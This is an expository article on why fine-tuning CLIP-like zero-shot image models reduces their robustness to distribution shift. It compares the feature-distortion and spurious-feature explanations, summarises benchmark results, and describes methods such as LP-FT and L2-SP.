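# Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models: preserving the original domain or suppressing spurious features

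## What fine-tuning does to a zero-shot model

Robust fine-tuning is the problem of training a general-purpose model further on one task without making it worse on images that differ from the new training data. The problem arises mainly with zero-shot models, which classify images by matching them to written labels and so need no training on the task itself. The main example is CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. It stays unusually accurate when the style or source of the images changes. Fine-tuning makes it more accurate on data like the new training data, but often less accurate on other data. Researchers have offered two main explanations. The model may drift away from its original domain, the broad data it first learned from, or it may learn misleading regularities from the smaller dataset, such as the background against which an animal usually appears.

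### How CLIP learns, and how a label becomes a classifier

Older image classifiers mostly learned from pictures that people had sorted into a fixed list of categories. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) used captions instead. They gathered 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, and they kept at most 20,000 pairs per query so that a few popular subjects would not dominate.

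CLIP consists of two neural networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each turns its input into a list of numbers, an embedding, and both lists have the same length, so a picture and a sentence can be compared directly. Training proceeds in batches of N pairs (N was 32,768). The model computes the similarity of every image in the batch to every caption, and the task is to pick out the N pairings that really occurred from the N × N possible ones. Let x_i and y_i be the embeddings of the i-th image and its caption, scaled to length one. The contrastive loss, in the form that Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *StarFT*, give it, is

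$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_i\cdot y_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{x_i\cdot y_i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{x_j\cdot y_i/\tau}}\right)$$

The first fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption for image i, among all N captions. The second is the probability that it gives to the right image for caption i, among all N images. The loss is low when both are near one, so training raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers that of all other pairs. The temperature τ, which is learned along with the rest of the model, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. At its starting value of 0.07, a caption that beats a rival by 0.1 in similarity is about four times as probable. At 0.01, the lowest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, the same lead makes it about 22,000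 times as probable.

Radford and colleagues chose to match whole captions because it made training more efficient. They had first trained a network to predict the exact words of each caption, but it learned to recognise ImageNet classes three times more slowly than a simple baseline that ignored word order. Replacing prediction with the contrastive task made that baseline another four times more efficient.

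Nothing in this training mentions a list of classes. To get a classifier, one writes a caption for each class ("a photo of a husky", "a photo of a beagle"), passes the captions through the text encoder, and compares the results with the embedding of the image. The class with the most similar caption wins. In symbols, if g(x) is the image embedding and the k caption embeddings form the columns of a matrix W, the scores for the k classes are

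$$f(x) = g(x)^{\top} W$$

This is an ordinary linear classifier, like the final layer of most image networks, but its weights come from the text encoder and not from labelled images. Accuracy depends somewhat on the wording of the text. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has "crane" as both the machine and the bird), and captions are rarely one word long. Using the frame "A photo of a …" adds 1.3 percentage points on ImageNet, and averaging over 80 such frames adds another 3.5. The best CLIP model reached 76.2% on ImageNet in this way, matching the original ResNet-50, a standard network trained on all 1.28 million labelled ImageNet photographs.

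### Linear probe and full fine-tuning

Training on labelled data for a task can usually improve on the zero-shot classifier, and there are two common ways to do it. A linear probe trains only the last layer, the matrix W, and leaves the image encoder unchanged. Full fine-tuning (or end-to-end fine-tuning) changes the encoder's weights as well. Both usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises the model for giving low probability to the correct label. In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) started full fine-tuning from the zero-shot W, so the model began with the classifier built from captions and gradually moved away from it.

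Training a linear probe leaves the embedding of every image unchanged and only changes how the classifier weights its components. Full fine-tuning can change the embeddings themselves, including those of kinds of images that don't appear in the new data.

Radford and colleagues mostly used linear probes rather than full fine-tuning because they wanted to measure pretraining. Full fine-tuning generally scores higher, but it adapts the features to each dataset, which can hide what pretraining failed to learn. Their paper therefore left open how full fine-tuning would affect CLIP's robustness.

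### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The reference distribution is the one used for fine-tuning, and reference accuracy is accuracy on new test images from it. Shifted accuracy is accuracy on test images from another distribution. These images usually come from five variants of ImageNet, which differ from the original in quite different ways.

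Of the shifted test sets, ImageNetV2 is the closest to ImageNet. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) built it by repeating the original collection process as faithfully as possible. The accuracy of existing models still fell by 11% to 14% on the new images, although their ranking hardly changed.

Two ImageNet variants change the image style. ImageNet-R, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) introduced, contains 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, such as paintings and sculptures. By contrast, ImageNet's annotators were told to collect "photos only, no painting, no drawings", as *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) points out. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), covers all 1,000 classes with 50 black-and-white images each. Its creators searched Google Images for "sketch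 of" followed by the class name and removed unsuitable results by hand.

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) built *ObjectNet* to reduce the biases in how objects are usually photographed. They had people photograph objects in their own homes with a random background, rotation and viewpoint for each picture, so a chair might lie on its side in a bathroom. Of ObjectNet's 313 classes, 113 overlap with ImageNet, and recognition models of the time did 40–45% worse on those classes than on ImageNet. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), contains unaltered natural images from 200 classes, selected because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. This filtering can remove images that a model classifies correctly by using a simple misleading cue.

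Two further datasets, iWildCam and FMoW, come from *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of distribution shifts that occur in real applications. The iWildCam task is to identify which of 182 animal species appears in a photo from a motion-triggered camera. The test photos come from cameras at locations not included in the training data, and light, vegetation and camera angle vary between cameras. The score is macro F1, which combines precision and recall for each species and averages the results over species, so rare animals count as much as common ones. FMoW consists of satellite images in 62 categories of building and land use. Its training images date from before 2013 and its test images from 2016 or later. The score under distribution shift is accuracy in the world region where the model does worst.

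Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built the Waterbirds dataset by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds, chosen to make the background a misleading cue. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds are on water and 95% of landbirds are on land. In the test set, each kind of bird is divided equally between the two backgrounds. The bird's shape is a core feature, which defines the class, while the background is a spurious feature, which only correlates with the class in the training data. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land, so a model can do very well in training while learning little about that case.

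### Two ways to score robustness

Accuracy on shifted images is a poor measure of robustness on its own, because it also rises when a model gets better at everything. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of one model with 80% accuracy on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, and another with 90% and 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops 14 points between the two tests, compared with five for the first.

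Their remedy is to compare each model with what one would expect from its reference accuracy. They plotted 78 ordinary ImageNet models, with no special robustness training, by their accuracy on the two tests, and found that the points fall close to a straight line once both axes have a logit scale (each accuracy a becomes log(a/(1 − a))). This line supplies a baseline β, the shifted accuracy to expect at a given reference accuracy. Effective robustness is the distance of a model f above it:

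$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shift}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Suppose ordinary models with 80% reference accuracy reach 68% on the shifted test, and those with 90% reach 80% (these baseline values are invented). Then the first model in the example has an effective robustness of +7 points, and the second has −4 points.

The measure can mislead if used by itself, because an intervention can raise ρ while lowering both accuracies. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change an intervention makes in shifted accuracy, and look for gains on both measures. Very few of the 204 models in their study improved on both. More varied training data was the only thing that helped across several natural shifts, usually by a point or two, and some models trained on a hundred times the usual data showed no benefit. Zero-shot CLIP was therefore a surprise,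 since Radford and colleagues found that it closed up to 75% of the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on the shifted sets.

Effective robustness compares accuracy on whole test sets. To check whether a model relies on a particular spurious feature, researchers split the test set into groups by class and by that feature, measure accuracy on each group, and report the lowest, called worst-group accuracy. In an invented example, a classifier learns to tell huskies from beagles using photos in which most huskies are on snow and most beagles are on grass.

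| Group | Training photos | Test photos | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on snow | 950 | 100 | 98 | 98% |
| Husky on grass | 50 | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| Beagle on grass | 950 | 100 | 97 | 97% |
| Beagle on snow | 50 | 100 | 70 | 70% |

Worst-group accuracy is 61%. Average accuracy is 81.5% if all four groups count equally, but 95.9% if they are weighted by their share of the training photos, which makes the classifier look excellent. Sagawa and colleagues weighted their Waterbirds average by training share, and their real results are similar. After ordinary fine-tuning, their pretrained ResNet-50 classified every training image correctly, but its average accuracy was 97.3% and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%.

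### How much accuracy moves

Linear probes gave the first sign that training a zero-shot model on one dataset can make it less robust. When Radford and colleagues trained a new last layer for CLIP on ImageNet, reference accuracy rose by 9.2 points, which they equated to roughly three years of progress in the field, but average accuracy on the shifted sets fell slightly. They also trained probes on different amounts of data, from one example per class to the whole dataset, and found that effective robustness declined as the training data grew.

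Wortsman and colleagues then measured the effect of full fine-tuning. Their main model was ViT-L/14@336px, the largest CLIP Vision Transformer, which has an input resolution of 336 pixels. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Test set | Zero-shot | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (reference) | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 |
| ImageNetV2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 |
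| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 |
| ObjectNet | 69.1 | 67.2 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7 | 76.1 | 65.4 |
| Average of the five shifted sets | 73.4 | 72.6 | 68.6 |

Full fine-tuning raises accuracy on ImageNet by 9.6 points and lowers average accuracy on the five shifted test sets by 4.8. Accuracy rises by 6.3 points on ImageNetV2, which imitates ImageNet, but falls on the other four, by between 3.0 points on sketches and 12.3 on ImageNet-A. The changes within each row are meaningful, but the rows are not comparable with one another because ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A cover only 200 classes.

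The linear probe gets most of the gain with a much smaller loss in shifted accuracy, 0.8 points on average. Its effective robustness falls by more than that because β has also risen, since an ordinary model with 85% on ImageNet should do considerably better on shifted images than one with 77%. Radford and colleagues found that a probe trained on all of ImageNet had lost almost all of zero-shot CLIP's advantage.

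How much accuracy a model loses under distribution shift depends a good deal on the training recipe. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that plain fine-tuning of ViT-B/16, a smaller CLIP model, raises accuracy from 68.35% to 81.30% on ImageNet but lowers it from 77.6% to 65.6% on ImageNet-R and from 50.1% to 36.6% on ImageNet-A. Kim and colleagues also reach 81.3% on ImageNet with plain fine-tuning of the same model, but their fine-tuned model scores 71.3% on ImageNet-R and 44.5% on ImageNet-A. Averaged over the four shifted sets that both papers use (all but ObjectNet), accuracy falls by five points in *The Geometry of Robustness* and by less than half a point in Kim and colleagues' paper.

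Differences in the fine-tuning settings are the likely reason. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned ViT-B/16 for ten epochs (passes through the training data) at two learning rates, one ten times the other. The two models ended up 0.3 points apart on ImageNet but up to 8 points apart on the shifted sets. Someone who chooses settings by reference accuracy, often the only accuracy available, cannot see the larger gap. Training length also matters. *Re-calibrated Contrastive Loss for Transformation-Aware Prompt Conditioning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes models whose accuracy on shifted data gradually declines as they fit the fine-tuning data better. When a new method beats "standard fine-tuning" by a few points, part of that lead may therefore come from the settings used for the baseline.

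Fine-tuning does not always lower accuracy on shifted data, because accuracy can fall only if the zero-shot model was reasonably accurate there to begin with. Zero-shot CLIP is weak on the two *WILDS* datasets, presumably because web captions seldom name antelope species or types of land use. Wortsman and colleagues found that full fine-tuning raised its iWildCam score from 15.1 to 52.1 on familiar cameras and from 15.5 to 39.9 on new ones. On FMoW, it raised accuracy from 28.0% to 73.3% on the reference test and from 23.8% to 46.0% in the worst region of the shifted test. On both datasets, the reference score rose more than the shifted score, opening a gap that had barely existed before.

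### Two explanations

Radford and colleagues asked whether their linear probe had gained its 9.2 points mainly by exploiting spurious correlations, but said they had no confident answer. According to Kim and colleagues, who favour the spurious-feature explanation, most later work on robust fine-tuning instead attributed the loss to domain shift. To illustrate both explanations, suppose that people usually photograph huskies on snow and that the fine-tuning set consists of such photographs.

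The domain-shift explanation is that CLIP is robust because of what it learned from 400 million varied image-caption pairs, and that fine-tuning damages some of this knowledge. The model has learned from web captions to recognise huskies in snapshots, cartoons and pencil drawings. The fine-tuning set contains only photographs, so the training objective does nothing to preserve how the model handles drawings as its weights change. The model gets worse at recognising drawn huskies, and would do so even if half of the dogs in the photographs had been standing on grass. If this explanation is right, accuracy should fall most on images unlike the fine-tuning data, whatever their background, and the loss should grow as the model moves further from its zero-shot version. Keeping the model close to that version, for instance by averaging the old and new weights, should recover much of the lost accuracy.

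According to the spurious-feature explanation, fine-tuning does harm by teaching the model to rely on misleading cues. Snow is easy to detect and predicts the label "husky" in most of the training photos, so the model comes to rely more on white ground and less on the dog's ears and muzzle. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) found similar pairings in ImageNet, such as bird feeders with the class "hummingbird" and water jets with "fireboat". If this explanation is right, errors should be most common on huskies on grass and other dogs on snow, and worst-group accuracy can fall while average accuracy rises. Fine-tuning on huskies divided evenly between snow and grass should prevent most of the damage, as should a method such as StarFT, which tries to stop the model from learning cues like background and texture.

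## The domain-shift explanation: fine-tuning damages what pretraining taught

Under the domain-shift explanation, training on photographs can damage what CLIP has learned about drawings. This is surprising because a photograph of a husky doesn't contradict anything the model has learned about drawings of huskies. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) proved that such damage can occur in a simple model.

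### How fitting one domain spoils the others

Their model is a network of two linear layers. The first layer, B, turns an input x of d numbers into k features, where k is much smaller than d. The second layer, the head v, combines the features into a single prediction:

$$f(x) = v^{\top} B x$$

The correct answers come from a network of the same form, with ideal features B⋆ and an ideal head v⋆, so the same features are right for every input, familiar or not. Pretraining has already brought the feature layer close to B⋆. The head is new and starts at zero or at random. Training follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

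Let the training inputs be the rows of a matrix X, and let Y hold the correct answers. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the feature layer is

$$\nabla_B = 2\,v\,(XB^{\top}v - Y)^{\top}X$$

Because the gradient has X at its right-hand end, it has no effect on Bu when a direction u is at right angles to every training input, since then Xu = 0. The features of u stay exactly as pretraining left them, while features along the directions of the training data change. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change feature distortion. It causes errors because the same head is applied to both changed and unchanged features, but training fits it to the changed ones.

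Suppose inputs have two coordinates and the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, so the true weights are (2, 2). Pretraining has supplied one feature with weights (1, 1), which is correct except for its scale. Every training input lies on the first axis, like (1, 0), whose correct answer is 2. A linear probe can change only the head weight v, and it fits the data with v = 2. The overall weights are then 2 × (1, 1) = (2, 2), so the probe is right everywhere, including on the second axis, where it had no training data.

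Now let full fine-tuning start from v = 0 with feature weights (b₁, b₂) = (1, 1). No training input has a second coordinate, so b₂ stays at 1. The head and b₁ both move until their product is 2:

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(2 - v b_1)\,b_1, \qquad \frac{db_1}{dt} = 2(2 - v b_1)\,v$$

Multiplying the first equation by v and the second by b₁ gives the same right-hand side, so v² and b₁² grow at the same rate and v² − b₁² stays at its starting value of 0 − 1 = −1. Training ends when vb₁ = 2, which gives v ≈ 1.25 and b₁ ≈ 1.60. The overall weights are then (2, 1.25). The model gets every training answer right, but it outputs 1.25 for the input (0, 1), where the correct answer is 2.

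| Training | Head | Features | Overall weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 2 | (1, 1) | (2, 2) |
| Full fine-tuning from head 0 | 1.25 | (1.60, 1) | (2, 1.25) |
| The same, stopped when the head reaches 1 | 1 | (1.41, 1) | (1.41, 1) |
| Full fine-tuning from head 1.8 | 1.85 | (1.08, 1) | (2, 1.85) |

Stopping the training early, a common remedy for ordinary overfitting, does not help here. Because b₂ is always 1, the weight on the second axis always equals the head, which climbs from 0 to 1.25 and never comes near 2. Stopping sooner only adds an error on the first axis.

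The main theorem extends this to many dimensions and to every moment of training. It assumes that the training inputs leave more than k dimensions unexplored, that the shifted test inputs vary in all directions, and that every combination of the pretrained features depends at least partly on the unexplored ones. The shifted error L then satisfies

$$\sqrt{L} \;\ge\; \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\lVert w_\star\rVert)}{(1+\lVert w_\star\rVert)^2}-\epsilon\right)$$

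Here σ_min(Σ) measures how much the shifted inputs vary in the direction where they vary least, and w⋆ is the vector of true overall weights. The angle θ measures how far the pretrained features are from lying entirely in the unexplored directions. The distance between the pretrained and the ideal features is at most ε. The starting head v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀·v⋆)² − (v⋆·v⋆)²|, which is zero if v₀ equals the true head v⋆.

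With perfect features (ε = 0) and a head that starts out wrong, the bound is positive, so full fine-tuning always makes errors on shifted data, whereas a linear probe makes none. The theorem applies to the example if its features have length one and it has an unused third coordinate. It then guarantees an error of at least 0.39 (in units of √L, with Σ the identity matrix), but the bound is loose, since gradient flow ends with an error of 1.06.

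The proof shows that the fine-tuned model makes errors whether or not its head reaches v⋆. Inputs in the unexplored directions keep their old features, so the model can answer correctly there only if the head is close to v⋆. But the head starts far away, and the two layers change together, as v² and b₁² do in the example. Moving the head all the way to v⋆ therefore changes the features along the training directions so much that the answers there become wrong. If the head stops short, the answers in the unexplored directions stay wrong.

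This model has no spurious features. The second coordinate is always zero in training, so it cannot mislead the network, and simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to prefer easy cues, plays no part. The domain-shift explanation can therefore work without the spurious-feature explanation. It may not describe CLIP, though, because the theorem guarantees errors in only some unexplored directions and covers only linear networks. Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* that single-output networks of this kind have the same inductive bias whether training changes their features a lot or hardly at all. In the somewhat richer networks they analyse, the relative size of the layers' initial weights, set before pretraining, affects whether fine-tuning reuses old features, refines them or does both. One has to measure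 how much a real network distorts its features.

### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues compared linear probes with full fine-tuning on ten pairs of training and test data. They used CLIP's ViT-B/16 for ImageNet and various pretrained ResNet-50s for the rest. The figures are accuracies on the shifted test data, in per cent.

| Training data | Test data | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
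|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet sketches | Photographs, clip art, paintings | 79.7 | 55.5 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 70.6 | 52.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 45.7 | 27.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 46.4 | 40.5 |
| FMoW, North America | FMoW, Africa and Europe | 36.6 | 32.0 |
| Living-17 (17 animal groups) | Other kinds of animal in each group | 82.2 | 77.8 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | STL, same classes | 85.1 | 82.4 |
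| Entity-30 (30 broad categories) | Other members of each category | 63.2 | 60.7 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 69.7 | 71.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1, a close replica | 82.7 | 92.3 |
| Average | | 66.2 | 59.3 |

Full fine-tuning averaged 85% on the reference data, against 83% for the linear probe, but only 59% against 66% on the shifted data. It did worse on every shift except ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1, both built to resemble the original test set. The average gap on the shifted data depends heavily on three of the ten datasets: DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A. Over the other seven, the linear probe leads by only about one point. On DomainNet, unusually, full fine-tuning also did worse on the reference data, by five points, perhaps because there were only about 20,000 training images.

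Early stopping helped little, as the theory would suggest. Kumar and colleagues let each method choose its stopping point and learning rate by looking at the shifted test data, which nobody could do in practice. Full fine-tuning still rose only to 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for the linear probe.

They also measured the distortion directly, as the distance between an image's features before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance was 0.0188 for reference images and 0.0167 for shifted ones. This difference is small, though it is in the expected direction and far larger than the measurement error. In the linear model, features in the unexplored directions do not move, whereas here the features of shifted images moved almost as far as those of reference images. Black bears and polar bears presumably have too much in common for a network to change its features for one without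 changing them for the other. These measurements support the mechanism less strongly than the accuracies support its consequences.

The argument depends on good pretrained features. When Kumar and colleagues trained a weaker network, pretrained with an older method (MoCo-v1), on Living-17, full fine-tuning beat linear probing on the shifted data too, by 71% to 66%. This fits the gains from full fine-tuning on iWildCam and FMoW, where zero-shot CLIP was weak. A similar contrast between models appears outside vision. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) reports that full fine-tuning did worse than a linear probe in 28 of 109 conditions on recordings of brain activity. Full fine-tuning hurt one model, EEGPT, in 19 of its 24 conditions, but improved another, CBraMod, in 19 of 25. The paper attributes EEGPT's losses to feature distortion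 but does not test a remedy that would confirm this.

### Training the head first

If a poor starting head causes the distortion, a good one should prevent it. Kumar and colleagues therefore trained a linear probe first and then fine-tuned the whole network from there, a procedure called LP-FT. In the worked example, linear probing already gives v = 2 and zero training error, so the second stage changes nothing. Starting the head at 1.8 works nearly as well and ends with weights of (2, 1.85). Kumar and colleagues proved that LP-FT makes no errors on shifted data when the features are perfect. Real features are always imperfect, and for imperfect features they could not prove an upper limit on the error.

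In the experiments, LP-FT had the best average accuracy on both reference data (85.7%) and shifted data (68.9%). It beat full fine-tuning by almost ten points under shift, and on ImageNet it used the same amount of computation. Features also moved far less. On Living-17, the distances fell to 0.0011 for reference images and 0.0009 for shifted ones. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) derives a similar effect for a two-layer linear model, in which training the head alone for longer makes the features move less once the rest of the network is trained too.

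LP-FT is less reliable when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, study a nonlinear network that already has all but one of the features it needs. A linear probe cannot add the missing feature, so it compensates by giving the existing features the wrong weights. When full fine-tuning then starts to learn the missing feature, the head has to change again, and the old features change with it. They write that LP-FT "only delays feature distortion". In a simulation with 20 old features, one new feature and 4,000 training examples, LP-FT did well at first, but its test error then rose, and it ended up distorting the old features about as much as full fine-tuning did.

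Two alternatives kept the old features almost intact in this simulation while learning the new one. One gives the head a much higher learning rate than the feature layer. In the worked example, a head that learns 100 times as fast ends with weights of about (2, 1.96), even when it starts at zero. The other, L2-SP, penalizes moving the feature layer's weights away from their pretrained values. Both took many more passes through the data to reach their best results. The ranking was different on real images. Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT beat both a faster head and an explicit penalty on Living-17, perhaps because the pretrained network already had the features that Living-17 requires, so LP-FT had little to readjust.

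CLIP does not need a random head, because the classifier built from captions is already good. Kumar and colleagues suggest using it in place of the linear probe. Wortsman and colleagues had done so, and their largest model still lost 4.8 points under shift. A bad starting head may explain part of the damage in the ten-dataset test, where full fine-tuning of ViT-B/16 from a random head reached only 52.4% on ImageNet-R, against 65.6% and 71.3% in the two other papers that fine-tuned the same model. It cannot explain the loss that remains when the head comes from captions, but the readjustment that Boursier and Flammarion describe might, since even a good caption classifier has to change during training.

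### Where the robustness comes from

The argument so far assumes that CLIP's features are good outside the fine-tuning domain. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) considers five possible causes: the number of training images, their distribution, the use of captions in training, the use of written prompts at test time, and the contrastive loss.

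To isolate the effect of captions, they recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from Flickr. They then trained one network on these texts using CLIP's method, and another on the photographs' usual class labels. The two networks had about the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Giving the caption-trained network OpenAI's trained text encoder raised its accuracy but not its effective robustness. Even with the best captions, accuracy was only 31.5% on ImageNet and 2.7% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from language on sketches.

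CLIP does become more robust when trained on YFCC-15M, a set of 15 million captioned Flickr images. In a second experiment, Fang and colleagues tried to get the same result from these images with hardly any language. They pretrained an image encoder on the images alone, labeled 1.7 million of them by searching the captions for ImageNet class names, and fine-tuned the encoder on these as an ordinary classifier. It reached 35.7% on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted sets. CLIP, trained on the same source with full captions, reached 37.9% and 19.9%, and the two had similar effective robustness.

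The remaining candidates did not explain the robustness either. More than a hundred prompt variations produced no real gain, and contrastive training on ImageNet images gave little or no effective robustness. Earlier work had shown that training on a random subset of a dataset lowers accuracy without changing effective robustness, which rules out dataset size. That left the distribution of the training images as the explanation. Language helps indirectly, because captions allow training on varied images that nobody has sorted into classes.

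In *Quality Not Quantity*, Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) found that broader data do not always make a more robust model. They trained CLIP models on six sources, including Wikipedia, Reddit and the stock-photo site Shutterstock. Shutterstock gave the best results on ImageNet-Sketch and Reddit the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet, while on ImageNetV2 all six followed the same line. Mixing sources did not combine their strengths. A model trained half on YFCC and half on LAION, a collection of image-text pairs from the web, had an effective robustness between those of models trained on either source alone, whether it used 15 million images or all 30 million from both sources. Robustness seems to be specific to the kind of shift, and a source may do well on sketches because it contains sketches.

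### Whether CLIP had already seen the sketches

ImageNet-Sketch tests generalisation in models trained only on photographs, but it may not do so in models trained on web data. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so researchers study this with LAION-400M, a public dataset of similar size. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION-400M, compared with only 0.04% in ImageNet's training set.

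They then retrained CLIP without the LAION images closest to the test sketches. For each sketch, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar to the sketch than that one. This removed 8.3 million images from a deduplicated set of about 200 million. Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same reference accuracy, would score about 14%. Close matches to the test images therefore accounted for only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

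However, the deletion left many other drawings in the training data. If the test set contained a sketch of a dog, similar sketches had been deleted, but sketches of other things remained. A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that the pruned dataset still held at least 11 million of what they call renditions, which include sketches, paintings and clip art. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and used it to extract 57 million photographs from LAION. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which contained images of the wrong kind. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of CLIP models trained on equally large datasets.

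| Training images | Tested on photographs | Tested on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them. The proportion was about the same for training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, which suggests that more photographs would not close the gap. The second paper thus shows that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise from photographs to drawings came from training on drawings, which contradicts the more optimistic reading of the first paper. But the model trained on photographs alone kept its full effective robustness on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which also consist of photographs.

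Some real generalisation between styles remains. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) trained small CLIP models on photographs plus a controlled choice of other styles, and tested them on sketches. A model trained almost entirely on photographs reached 19.5% accuracy. Adding paintings, clip art and other styles, but no sketches, raised this to 30.1%. A model that had also trained on sketches of the tested classes reached 44.3%, so the other styles alone supplied a little under half of the possible gain. Adding sketches only of classes outside the test raised accuracy from 30.1% to 36.9%, and Kempf and colleagues think this may be why CLIP did so well in the 2023 pruning experiment.

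Generalisation failed on Quickdraw, a collection of crude line drawings. A model trained on Quickdraw images of some classes recognised 50.7% of new drawings from those classes, but only 1.7% of drawings from the others. Kempf and colleagues found that the network processed these drawings differently from other images, with less overlap in the neurons that mattered for each class. When a model generalised well, as with sketches and clip art, it used more of the same features for different styles.

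If CLIP recognises drawn huskies partly through features that only drawings activate, fine-tuning on photographs can neither maintain those features nor keep them matched to the head. Kumar and colleagues' linear model describes a similar situation. Fine-tuning is more likely to change features that drawings and photographs share, but the change might improve recognition of both. In either case, knowledge of particular domains seems worth keeping. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) tested a common technique that trains the whole image encoder to ignore which domain an image comes from. On CLIP, this did worse than ordinary fine-tuning, and the paper suggests that the model had lost too much of what it learned in pretraining. An alternative that encouraged the encoders to represent the domain, and only the classifying layer to ignore it, did better than ordinary fine-tuning, especially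 on the most unfamiliar data.

Lost knowledge of drawings cannot fully explain the drop in accuracy, though. Wortsman and colleagues measured the largest loss on ImageNet-A, and accuracy also fell on ObjectNet. Both datasets consist of photographs, so their domain shift must involve something other than style, such as odd viewpoints or unusual settings. Unusual settings would also cause errors in a classifier that relies on backgrounds.

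## Methods that keep the model close to its starting point

If fine-tuning makes CLIP less robust by undoing part of its pretraining, limiting how much the model changes should help. Methods can do this by keeping the weights near their original values, continuing to use the pretraining objective, or keeping the model's outputs close to those of the zero-shot model.

Results for plain fine-tuning vary so much between papers that only comparisons within one paper are strong evidence. For example, *Context-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2022) reports 65.0% accuracy on ImageNet-R for ViT-B/16 fine-tuned from its caption classifier, while *Lipsum-FT* (Nam, Heo and Lee, 2024) reports 68.5%.

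### Penalising distance from the original weights

The oldest of these methods predates CLIP. Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, wanted to stop image classifiers from losing useful knowledge during further training on small datasets. The usual safeguard against overfitting, weight decay, pulls every weight towards zero. They argued that zero is a poor target for a pretrained network, because its starting weights already contain relevant knowledge. Their method, L2-SP (SP stands for "starting point"), pulls the weights towards those starting values instead:

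$$\tilde{J}(w) = J(w) + \frac{\alpha}{2}\lVert w_S - w_S^0\rVert^2 + \frac{\beta}{2}\lVert w_{\text{new}}\rVert^2$$

Here J is the ordinary training loss, w_S are the weights that come from the pretrained network, and w_S⁰ are their starting values. Newly added layers have no pretrained values, so they get ordinary weight decay. In Bayesian terms, the penalty represents a prior belief that good weights lie near the pretrained ones, and α sets the strength of that belief.

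L2-SP penalises changes to all pretrained weights equally. Li and colleagues also tried a version that penalises changes to a weight more heavily if the network's predictions on its original task are sensitive to that weight, but they recommended the simpler L2-SP as the standard baseline.

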